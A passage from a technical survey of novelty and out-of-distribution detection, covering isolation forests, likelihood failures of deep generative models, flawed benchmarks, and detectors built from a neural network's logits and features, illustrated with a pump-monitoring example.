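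The program uses only a measure of similarity between pairs of readings, usually exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), and never computes φ(x). Two readings that are two standard deviations apart have a similarity of 0.67 if γ is 0.1, but only 0.02 if γ is 1. A small γ therefore gives a smooth boundary, while a large one can produce a separate boundary around each cluster of readings. Engineers who have no labelled faults have little evidence for choosing γ.

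Support vector data description encloses the readings in a sphere with centre c and radius R:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, with ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The constant C sets the penalty for leaving a reading outside the boundary. The two methods can produce the same boundary when they use the similarity measure above. That similarity falls to almost zero at long distances, so both methods give nearly the same score to a pump at 90 degrees and a sensor that reads 900. The score therefore does not reliably show which is further from normal.

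Deep versions train a neural network to do the mapping. The designer has to prevent a trivial solution in which the network maps every input to the centre of the sphere and so scores none of them as novel.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate a reading from the rest. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a small random sample of the record, often 256 readings.
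2. Pick a measurement at random, then a random cut between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Repeat within each part until every reading is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Build about 100 such trees and record how many cuts it takes, on average, to isolate the new reading.

Suppose a sample has nine temperatures between 58 and 62 degrees and one of 90. The first cut falls somewhere between 58 and 90, and any cut above 62 isolates the hot reading. The chance of that is 28 ÷ 32, or 87.5%. A reading in the middle of the group needs several more cuts. The usual score is

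s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of cuts and c is the number expected for a typical reading, about 10.2 in a sample of 256. An average of 10.2 cuts gives a score of 0.5, while an average of 4 gives 0.76.

The method is fast and needs no measure of distance. But each cut uses only one measurement, so the method is better suited to faults that push a single sensor to an extreme. The reading (63, 2.5) is within the usual range on both sensors, so the trees need a particular series of cuts to isolate it. Cuts also stay within the range of the sample, so a reading of 900 degrees follows the same path as a reading of 90 if 90 is already beyond that range.

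### The likelihood failure of deep generative models

A photograph contains thousands of numbers, too many for an ordinary density estimate. Deep generative models, neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, seemed to solve this problem because several kinds can also compute the density of any image, usually called its likelihood. A designer could then flag images with a low likelihood.

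In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with Glow, a model that converts an image by reversible steps into a point from a simple Gaussian. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained a model on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and gave it handwritten digits (MNIST). The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

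| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | New animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | New clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

In both cases the unfamiliar images got the higher likelihood. A colour image in this test has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A detector that flags low likelihood would pass the house numbers and flag the animals first. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of giving photographs of animals a higher likelihood.

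Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that images of house numbers received the higher likelihood because of the conversion factor between scales, which makes density scores depend on how engineers describe an event. The factor did account for the result in the standard Glow. But when they built a version in which the factor was the same for every image, house numbers still received the higher likelihood.

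Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the other set: the average pixel values are similar, but the house numbers vary less. For the version with a constant factor, they derived an approximate gap in log-likelihood of

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) ÷ 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance between the two sets in the three colour channels. The α terms depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple Gaussian. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts the same failure whatever the network learns. The formula is a rough approximation that assumes equal means, but it also correctly predicts that greyer images score higher. Completely uniform images had the highest likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper, likewise describes the failure as most likely when the unfamiliar data are "simpler"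 than the training data.

The same thing can happen with the pumps. If both sensors break and stick at their average values, every reading is (60, 3.0) and D² is zero, which is the best possible score under the Gaussian model.

#### Typicality

One fix is to flag events that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a Gaussian with many dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but almost no samples fall there. With d independent measurements of equal variance, nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from the mean, because there is much more space at that distance than close to the mean. For an image with 3,072 values, that is about 55 standard deviations.

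Their test takes a batch of M events and compares the average score with H, the average for the training data:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

The test flags a batch if its average score differs from the normal average by more than ε, a limit that the designers set by drawing random batches from normal data they kept out of training. Healthy pumps have an average D² of 2, and an average over 100 independent readings would vary by about 0.2. A hundred readings from the sensors stuck at the mean have an average D² of zero, which is below normal by about ten times that variation. A single reading at the mean would not reveal the fault, so the operator has to wait for a batch.

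The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from 2018, but its success varied drastically between generative models given the same pair of image sets. It also fails when unfamiliar data typically scores within the normal range, which the paper presents as an expected limit of the approach.

#### Likelihood ratios

Another fix is to compare two models. Ren and colleagues in 2019 trained a second model on altered copies of the training images, so that it would learn the background but not the content. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. If plain images are probable under both models, the subtraction removes their advantage. The second model is a practical form of Le Lan and Dinh's background distribution, so this method needs the same guess about abnormal events. A good guess gives the best possible test for that kind of event, but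 the test may be poor for other kinds.

#### Is the model wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to the reasoning behind typicality. That reasoning implies that house numbers have a high density in the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs but occupy so little space there that they never turn up. If so, the two kinds of image overlap, and no detector could separate them perfectly. The paper also proves that a faulty model could then detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect model of normal ones. This would happen if the faulty model learned something proportional to p/q, where p is the density of normal images and q the density of unfamiliar ones.

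Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the two kinds of images do not overlap at all, because nobody would expect to ever draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles. The correct density for a house number would then be zero, and the trained model's estimate would be wrong. On this account, a perfect model would detect every house number, and typicality tests work by compensating for the trained model's errors.

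Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) took the other side in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argued that a good model can still fail a likelihood test, because the typical region of a distribution can differ from its high-density region. Settling the dispute would require the true density of a house-number image under the distribution of animal photographs, which nobody can measure. Zhang and colleagues explain these particular images more naturally, but their account offers a designer little immediate help, because the 2018 formula suggests that at least one type of model would keep making the error however long it trained.

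The problem remained open in 2026. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that generative models still do worse at this task than dedicated discriminative ones, and proposes examining parts of an image separately. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes another fix. Other researchers have kept the generative models but stopped relying on the likelihood. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes detectors that add noise to an image, let a diffusion model remove it, and measure what changed. Its own detector keeps several such measurements at different noise levels, and matched or beat leading detectors on image and tabular data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggested a simpler safeguard that is still sensible, which is to compare any deep model with an ordinary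 Gaussian that includes all the correlations between variables.

### Benchmarks on tabular data

Tabular data, like the pump readings, have one row per event and one column per measurement. For several years, researchers compared detectors mainly on ADBench, a collection of 57 data sets that Han, Hu and colleagues published in 2022. Simple methods did surprisingly well on it. DTE's designers compared it with 23 other detectors there in 2024. DTE came first, and the k-th nearest neighbour, a method from 2000, came second. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several studies in which deep models did not consistently beat strong classical methods on tabular data.

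Ding and colleagues argue that this result depends as much on ADBench as on the methods. DTE treats abnormal events as normal ones with random noise added to every measurement, and plain distance also weighs every measurement, so both should do well on events that stand out on many measurements at once. They infer that most abnormal events in ADBench are of this kind. A fault that disturbs only two of 50 sensors would be harder for both methods to detect. Some of the data sets are near-duplicates, and one has only ten abnormal events. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) reports that the official software duplicates the rows of twelve small data sets before dividing them into training and test data, so most of their test rows also appear in the training data.

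The replacement that Ding and colleagues built, MacrOData, has 2,446 data sets in three groups:

- 790 have real anomalies with labels such as "fraud" or "failure". The researchers searched a library of 627 million tables and inspected the last 2,907 candidates by hand.
- 856 come mostly from ordinary classification problems. The largest category serves as normal and a sample of the others as abnormal.
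- 800 are artificial, with known types of abnormal event.

The researchers trained each of 14 detectors on half of the normal events and tested it on the other half and all the abnormal ones. They ranked the detectors on each data set by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flags that turn out to matter) against the detection rate. They averaged the results of each classical or deep method over several settings. The win rate below is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a method won, with a tie counting as half a win.

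| Method | Type | Average rank (of 14) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Foundation model | 4.84 | 69% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | Density | 4.88 | 68% |
| TabPFN-OD | Foundation model | 5.22 | 66% |
| DTE, neighbour version | Distance | 6.12 | 59% |
| Local outlier factor | Distance | 6.20 | 58% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Distance | 6.68 | 55% |
| DTE, neural network version | Deep | 6.78 | 52% |
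| One-class support vector machine | Boundary | 8.15 | 44% |
| Isolation forest | Isolation | 9.56 | 34% |
| NPT-AD | Deep, reconstruction | 11.44 | 19% |

A foundation model here is a network trained once on many data sets. It takes a plant's normal readings as input and scores new ones without further training. OutFormer has about 45 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. It came first overall and ran faster than the ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, which finished only 0.04 of a rank behind.

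Four of the five people who made MacrOData also wrote the paper that introduced OutFormer, so an independent test would be useful. The MacrOData team has withheld the answers for 200 of the data sets to allow blind comparisons. On the 856 data sets drawn mostly from classification, the team's significance test showed no reliable difference between OutFormer and the Gaussian mixtures.

Averaging over settings makes sense for novelty detection, because engineers without labelled faults cannot tell which setting is best. But it penalizes methods with many settings. The average for the one-class support vector machine, for instance, included runs with ν = 0.8, a value few engineers would choose because it lets up to four-fifths of the normal training data fall outside the boundary. Averaging penalized the deep methods most, and the paper attributes their poor results mainly to sensitivity to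 settings. Sensitivity does not explain the poor performance of isolation forests, whose results changed little from one setting to another.

On the artificial data, the methods' rankings depended heavily on the type of abnormal event. When the researchers created abnormal events by widening the spread of a Gaussian mixture on some measurements, OutFormer had an average rank of 1.34 (lower is better) and TabPFN-OD 8.40. When they broke the causal links between measurements instead, OutFormer's average rank worsened to 6.76 and TabPFN-OD's improved to 3.10. The ensemble of Gaussian mixtures varied less, with average ranks of 4.70 on the first type and 3.40 on the second. A plant that expects faults like the hot, unusually still pump would want a method that is good at detecting broken relationships between measurements.

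Classifiers trained on labelled examples beat all of these methods by a wide margin. This result is partly due to how the methods were tested. The researchers kept only real data sets in which a classifier could separate normal from abnormal events reasonably well, and a benchmark contains the same kinds of abnormality throughout.

### Benchmarks on time series

Pump readings also form a time series, in which a fault may last for hours. Scoring a detector minute by minute can therefore understate how useful it is. If a fault lasts 500 minutes and the detector flags only one of them, the operator has probably had enough warning, but the detection rate is one in 500.

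Researchers dealt with this through a convention called point adjustment, which counts an entire anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it (*PaAno*, 2026). They then usually reported F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R into one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A detector that flags 1% of all minutes at random is useless. Over 10,000 minutes that include one 500-minute fault, it raises about five flags during the fault and 95 at other times. It has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of flagging the fault at least once. If it does, point adjustment counts all 500 fault minutes as correctly flagged, instead of about five.

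| | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 1% | 5% | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 100% | 84% | 0.91 |

The adjustment multiplies correct flags by the length of the fault but counts each false alarm once. An operator would see one fault and 95 false alarms, so the reported precision of 84% is misleading.

Published results had this problem. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in 2022 Kim and colleagues gave random scores to two standard data sets from water plants, SWaT and WADI. After point adjustment, the random scores had a higher F1 than every leading model. Garg and colleagues reproduced the inflation and found that, under stricter measures, PCA and simple autoencoders beat complex deep models.

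Later work mostly supports this. Liu and Paparrizos published a corrected benchmark, TSB-AD, in 2024. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that classical methods and simple neural networks did better on it than complex ones, both for single sensors and for several at once. The same paper describes other recent comparisons in which a PCA method that simply rescales its errors outperformed every other method. One possible reason is that many complex detectors learn little more than a linear pattern, as a critique cited in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* found. These results come from particular benchmarks, and a deep network might still help on a sensor with complicated patterns, but an engineer buying one should ask for evidence that it outperforms PCA on the plant's own data.

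The measures that replaced point adjustment have weaknesses too. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them with random scores on six benchmarks. Depending on the measure, a single random run reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 2% to 11% of the series. Lyu then ran the random detector several times and kept only the best result, as a careless or dishonest researcher might. Under affiliation-F1, a popular measure, the best of three runs reached the 90% level on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 runs reached it on 98%. Under measures based on the ROC curve, it took about ten runs to reach that level on a quarter of the series. Measures based on precision and detection rate withstood this test on nearly every benchmark, which is why Lyu prefers them. The study is a single-author preprint, but others can rerun it with the published software.

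Researchers have not settled on one measure for evaluating detectors. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) advises strongly against point-adjusted F1 and prefers measures that score whole stretches of time. It also notes that detectors often do well on one measure without leading on the others.

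## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from inside a trained neural network

Many automated systems already contain a neural network trained for another task, such as sorting photographs into categories. Designers can reuse it as a novelty detector by computing a score from numbers the network already produces. This takes little extra computation and avoids estimating the likelihood of a whole photograph, the step at which deep generative models failed. The method works only if a network trained to tell known categories apart also responds differently to things that belong to none of them.

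Suppose the pump plant has a classifier that sorts thermal images of pumps into three categories: healthy, leaking seal and worn bearing. The network turns each image, layer by layer, into lists of internal numbers called features. Researchers usually mean the list just before the output layer. The output layer combines the features into one logit per category, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

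p_c = exp(z_c) ÷ Σⱼ exp(z_j)

### Scores from the output layer

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, scores each image by the highest of these probabilities (the maximum softmax probability). An image that gets 0.99 for "healthy" counts as familiar, and one that gets about a third for each category counts as unfamiliar.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. The energy score keeps the level:

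E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_c)

| Logits | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| (5, 0, −5) | 0.993 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

The two images have the same top probability, but the second has higher energy and so counts as more unfamiliar. The energy score assumes that an unfamiliar image will produce weak evidence for every category. Standard training does not ensure this, because it adjusts the network according to the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to every logit. Even so, the energy score often detects unfamiliar images better than top probability does. On three sets of images that differ clearly from the training data, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.895 for energy and 0.852 for top probability, using the standard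 network ResNet-50 for both.

### Scores from the features

Designers can also apply the distance methods for sensor readings to a network's features. For the Mahalanobis version, they compute the mean feature list μ_c of each category and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The score of an image with features h is its distance to the closest category:

s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

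The nearest-neighbour version works as it does for sensor readings, with the features of the training images as the record.

Results vary widely with the network and the images. With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.898 on photographs of textures but 0.637 on photographs of plants. A recent variant of the score first scales every feature vector to the same length. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. On six of the classifiers, this variant or a closely related method detected the largest number of unfamiliar images.

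### Disagreement and sample outliers

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Its members should agree on familiar inputs, so disagreement between them can serve as a novelty score. Averaging their probabilities is not enough to measure disagreement. If two networks both give 50% to "healthy" and 50% to "leaking seal", the average is evenly split, and it is also evenly split if one network is certain of "healthy" and the other of "leaking seal". A standard formula separates the two cases:

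uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

Measured as entropy, the uncertainty of both averages is 1 bit. In the first case, each member's uncertainty is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. In the second, each member's uncertainty is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

The methods so far use only normal data. Outlier exposure adds a collection of sample outliers to training. The network learns to classify normal images as before and to give every category the same probability on the outliers:

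total loss = loss on normal images + α × loss on outliers

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. The plant's engineers might add thermal images of compressors and radiators, with a target probability of one third for each pump category. For a network that processes text, designers can draw outliers from a broad collection of web pages such as C4, which *AP-OOD* (2026) gives as an example. Designers can instead give the classifier an extra category called "anything else".

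### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this whole family of methods has a flaw that better formulas cannot repair. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.
2. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own categories. It may never develop features that would mark out a new kind of input, if those features do not help with that task.
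3. A new kind of input can therefore have almost the same features as a known one. No score computed from the features can then separate the two, and neither can a score computed from the logits, because the network calculates the logits from the features.
4. Even when some features do differ, most may not, and the ones that matter depend on the new input. A designer with no examples of it has to use a general measure of distance, in which the irrelevant features add noise.
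5. Scores from the logits measure uncertainty about which known label applies. A familiar image can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can resemble a single category so strongly that the network gives it a near-certain label.

The second step of the argument is that training doesn't push a classifier to learn the useful features. It may learn them anyway, since features that separate 1,000 categories may happen to separate many other things. Most of the paper therefore tests how much this limits real detectors.

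### What the tests found

In the simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a network on small CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network with only three categories is close to the worst case, because it can recognise a cat by little more than fur and ears.

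Li and colleagues put their claim to a harder test using four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features of both normal and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-back images of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle because no real detector gets examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate normal images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other, often similar categories. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear classifier's flat boundary cannot.

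They next measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection. They ran principal component analysis on the normal and unfamiliar features together, kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A designer could not get this gain in practice, because the selection used the unfamiliar images themselves. The gain also did not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar images. In one network, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and plants.

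The tests of label uncertainty used photographs showing several objects, for which human annotators had accepted more than one label. These images are normal, but the networks were much less certain about them, and scores based on the logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks made the reverse error on photographs of striped patterns, labelling many of them with high confidence, and the scores did no better than chance.

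Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of normal images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it misses, called FPR@95. The detection rate at this threshold is 100% minus FPR@95. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, top probability had an average detection rate of about 34%. The rates for the largest logit, energy and entropy were all below 40%.

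### Larger networks, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger networks did better. On ImageNet-OOD, ResNet-50 detected 23% of unfamiliar images by top probability and 20% by largest logit. The biggest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on a very large set of internet images, detected 44% and 55% respectively. Its oracle still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best practical detector did much worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues stress that the gap closes slowly, though a rise from 20% to 55% would matter to an operator.

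Some of the improvement may come from networks having already seen the test images in earlier training, even though the images' categories are not among those the networks classify. In a comparison of 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" photographs came.

The case against ensembles is mainly theoretical. As normal data accumulate, the range of plausible networks narrows, so disagreement among them should shrink toward zero even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar images with more training data. But they varied only the last layer, using a Gaussian approximation to the range of plausible weights, and did not train separate networks. The data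 can determine the weights of a single layer, but complete networks with different starting points could agree on every normal image and still disagree on other images, where normal data do not determine their outputs. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary ensembles than the theory suggests.

Outlier exposure had mixed results. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with a separate set of outlier photographs became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image, but not handwritten digits, which look unlike any photograph. The training also taught the network to be unsure about a wide range of images, and its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy pictures, fell by more than 10%. Designers usually want a classifier to tolerate this kind of change, called covariate shift.

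A network trained with an "anything else" category can also miss unfamiliar inputs that look more like its known categories than like its examples of anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are like cups, but often accepted hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Combining scores from the features and the logits helped on some image sets but not others.

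### Later work on the argument

A detector fitted to sample outliers may learn to recognise the particular collection they came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this by fitting two kinds of linear rule to the features of 17 networks. They trained one kind on half of a set of unfamiliar images and tested it on the other half, as in the oracle experiment. They trained the other kind only on sets other than the one used in the test. They compared both with a simple distance score that needs no unfamiliar images.

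| Normal images | AUROC, fitted on the same set | AUROC, fitted on other sets | AUROC, no unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain over the simple score disappeared on a new test set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the detector performed worse when it was fitted with sample outliers than without them.

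The geometry explains why. Draw an arrow from the average features of normal images to the average features of one unfamiliar set, and let Δ be its length in standard deviations. Let θ be the angle between this arrow and the average arrow for the other unfamiliar sets. For a linear rule, the loss in separation on moving to a new set is approximately

Δ × (1 − cos θ)

If every unfamiliar set lay in the same direction from the normal images, the angle would be zero and there would be no loss. In the ImageNet networks, the average cosine was 0.418 for measurements that show which category an image is near and 0.910 for measurements that don't. With Δ = 2, the losses would be about 1.2 and 0.2 standard deviations, respectively. The formula's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

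Lee and Kang's result, though not a reply to Li and colleagues, supports the claim that the relevant features change from one kind of unfamiliar input to the next. It also makes the oracle's score an unrealistic target for a single detector that has to work on every kind, so part of the gap between the oracle and such a detector is not due to flaws in existing methods.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, addresses this argument and calls the two sets of findings complementary. In 19 tests on seven data sets, a classifier given labelled examples of normal and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector built from normal data alone matched this performance. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but its results show the same pattern with different data and a different internal signal.

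Other researchers have tried to change what the network learns. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one setting, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. What all the slides have in common does not help to tell one tissue from another, so training suppresses it. As a result, a picture of something else entirely may end up with features like those of a slide. In six of the eight image collections, the features varied in only about as many directions as there were categories. DINOv2, which learned from varied images without category labels, had the opposite weakness. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 98.9% of images from other settings but only 18.8% of new categories within the same setting.

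Their remedy is to train the classifier to reproduce part of DINOv2's features alongside its usual task. This raised the detection rate of three distance-based scores by an average of 11 to 13 percentage points on images from other settings, without reducing classification accuracy. The second step of Li and colleagues' argument is about standard training, so it need not hold if a designer can retrain the network.

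A designer who cannot retrain a network can use more of its layers to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) finds that the features of unfamiliar images overlap more with those of normal ones at the last layer than at earlier layers, so it scores the path an image's features take through all the layers. Adding this path to three single-layer detectors increased the detection rate in 135 to 150 of 160 comparisons, depending on the detector. Images from similar categories remained hard to separate.

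### Image benchmarks for near and far cases

Researchers divide unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which resemble the training categories, and "far" ones, which do not. The figures below come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used EVA02-L, a strong classifier for ImageNet-1k. The near and far labels for the first five sets follow OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark.

| Unfamiliar images | Type | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
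|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 98.8% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | Far | 94.2% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 78.8% | 0.941 |
| NINCO (hand-checked new categories) | Near | 83.1% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard (similar categories) | Near | 66.9% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 35.0% | 0.842 |

Each figure is the best result from 21 detectors on that set, so a designer who had to choose one detector in advance would do worse. Still, current methods can clearly detect far images. Training does not reward a classifier for learning what distinguishes plants from its own categories, yet this classifier's features separate them almost perfectly.

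The low figure for Fi-ImageNet-1k reflects how the dataset was built. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 test images of ImageNet-1k and left 2,597 without a category. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to examine each of these with the help of reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model. The annotators confirmed that 655 images show something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish originally labelled an electric ray. People had already mistaken these objects for known categories, so they are an unusually hard test. With 655 images, the sampling error is below 4 percentage points.

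The labels "near" and "far" are a rough guide to how hard an image is to detect. In the table, the classifier detected more of NINCO than of Textures. This may be partly because some Textures images show objects from the known categories, and the benchmark counts accepting them as an error. For older networks scored by top probability alone, *AOE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.880 for near images and 0.907 for far ones when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. With CIFAR-100, the AUROC is higher for near images (0.803) than for far ones (0.778).

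### Detectors that use category names

A vision-language model such as CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its description get similar features. A designer can define what is normal by listing category names, without collecting any images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this changes the detector's task to finding images that match none of the listed names, whether or not CLIP was trained on similar images. Many such images would not be novel under the definition of novelty as a difference from the data designers had.

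One method, NegLabel, adds a list of "negative" names for things that are not normal. It scores an image by the share of its similarity that falls on the normal names:

share = Σ exp(a_c ÷ 0.01) ÷ [Σ exp(a_c ÷ 0.01) + Σ exp(b_m ÷ 0.01)]

Here a_c is the image's similarity to a normal name, and b_m is its similarity to a negative name. Suppose there is one name of each kind. If the image's similarity is 0.30 to the normal name and 0.28 to the negative name, the normal share is 88%. If the similarity to the negative name rises to 0.32, the normal share falls to 12% and the detector would probably flag the image.

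Rozumnyi and colleagues tried different negative lists with eight vision-language models on their difficult images, again with 5% false alarms:

- With no negative names, the average detection rate was 22%.
- With 5,000 names from a general dictionary, it was 25%.
- With names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of each normal category, it was 41%.
- With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it was 86%.

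The best model reached 49% with a list that a designer could realistically compile, and 94% with the correct names. The best ordinary classifier reached 36% on the same images. So the features did contain the information needed to separate most of these images, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues. But extracting it required a good guess about what the unfamiliar objects would be, which is the problem they describe in the fourth step of their argument.

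Far images are again easier to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its own choice of negative names detects 82% of the far images in Textures, with an AUROC of 0.967, and 39% of the near images in NINCO, with an AUROC of 0.842. EVA02-L detected 83% of NINCO images with its best score, so a vision-language model is not always the better choice for near images.

### Language models and robots

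Networks that process text provide the same internal signals. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from many genres, including fiction and conversations. The unfamiliar inputs were sentence pairs based on image captions (SNLI) or adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles (QNLI). At a 5% false alarm rate, four scores based on the logits detected only 4% to 5% of the caption pairs, no better than flagging 5% of all inputs at random. For the Wikipedia pairs, the paper's table implies detection rates of 12% to 17%, although its text gives a figure below 8%.

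The caption pairs share the task and three possible labels of the training data, so BART may well label them correctly. If it does, many designers would not want them flagged. The result shows that label uncertainty does not reveal a change of source, but it does not show how many of the missed inputs would have caused mistakes.

Balachandran examined features instead of logits. One test used LayoutLMv3, a network that reads the text and layout of scanned documents. The detector switched off parts of the network in 25 fixed patterns and recorded how the features changed, which gave 77 numbers per document. It then used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far these numbers were from the values for normal documents.

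On memos, this detector first had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The reason was a mistake in the test. The memos counted as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's record of normal documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The same procedure with other kinds of document gave these results:

| Withheld document type | AUROC, response to switching parts off | AUROC, plain distance between features |
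|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.911 | 0.937 |
| Résumé | 0.888 | 0.880 |
| Form | 0.891 | 0.914 |
| Scientific paper | 0.818 | 0.862 |

The plain distance, which needs only one pass through the network, did better on three of the four. Detection could be much harder on text alone. When Balachandran withheld newsgroup posts about Apple hardware from a language model's training, every detector built from normal data had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60, while a classifier with labelled examples reached 0.882.

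Another signal for models that write text is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words in a passage. *AP-OOD* compares perplexity with distances between features for a model that summarises news articles. The network produces a list of features for each word in a summary, so the designer must also decide how to combine these lists. A plain average can hide a few strange words among many ordinary ones.

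A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and joint positions into the robot's next movement. Many policies output continuous movements and have no category logits, so the natural scores are feature distance and disagreement between several policies. Li and colleagues' reasoning about features would carry over to robots, though they did not test any. A policy trained to stack boxes is unlikely to develop features that respond to a human hand if no hand appeared in its training data, so a hand in the workspace might barely change the score. Engineers who test such a detector need to record unfamiliar scenes and failed movements separately, because a robot can stack boxes correctly in a new room and drop one in a familiar room.

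## Setting the threshold for a flag

The threshold determines how many normal events a system flags, so engineers can set it using only normal data. Because those data contain no information about faults, the guarantees of the methods below cover only false alarms. A detector that scored readings at random could meet most of these guarantees.

### The quantile of normal scores

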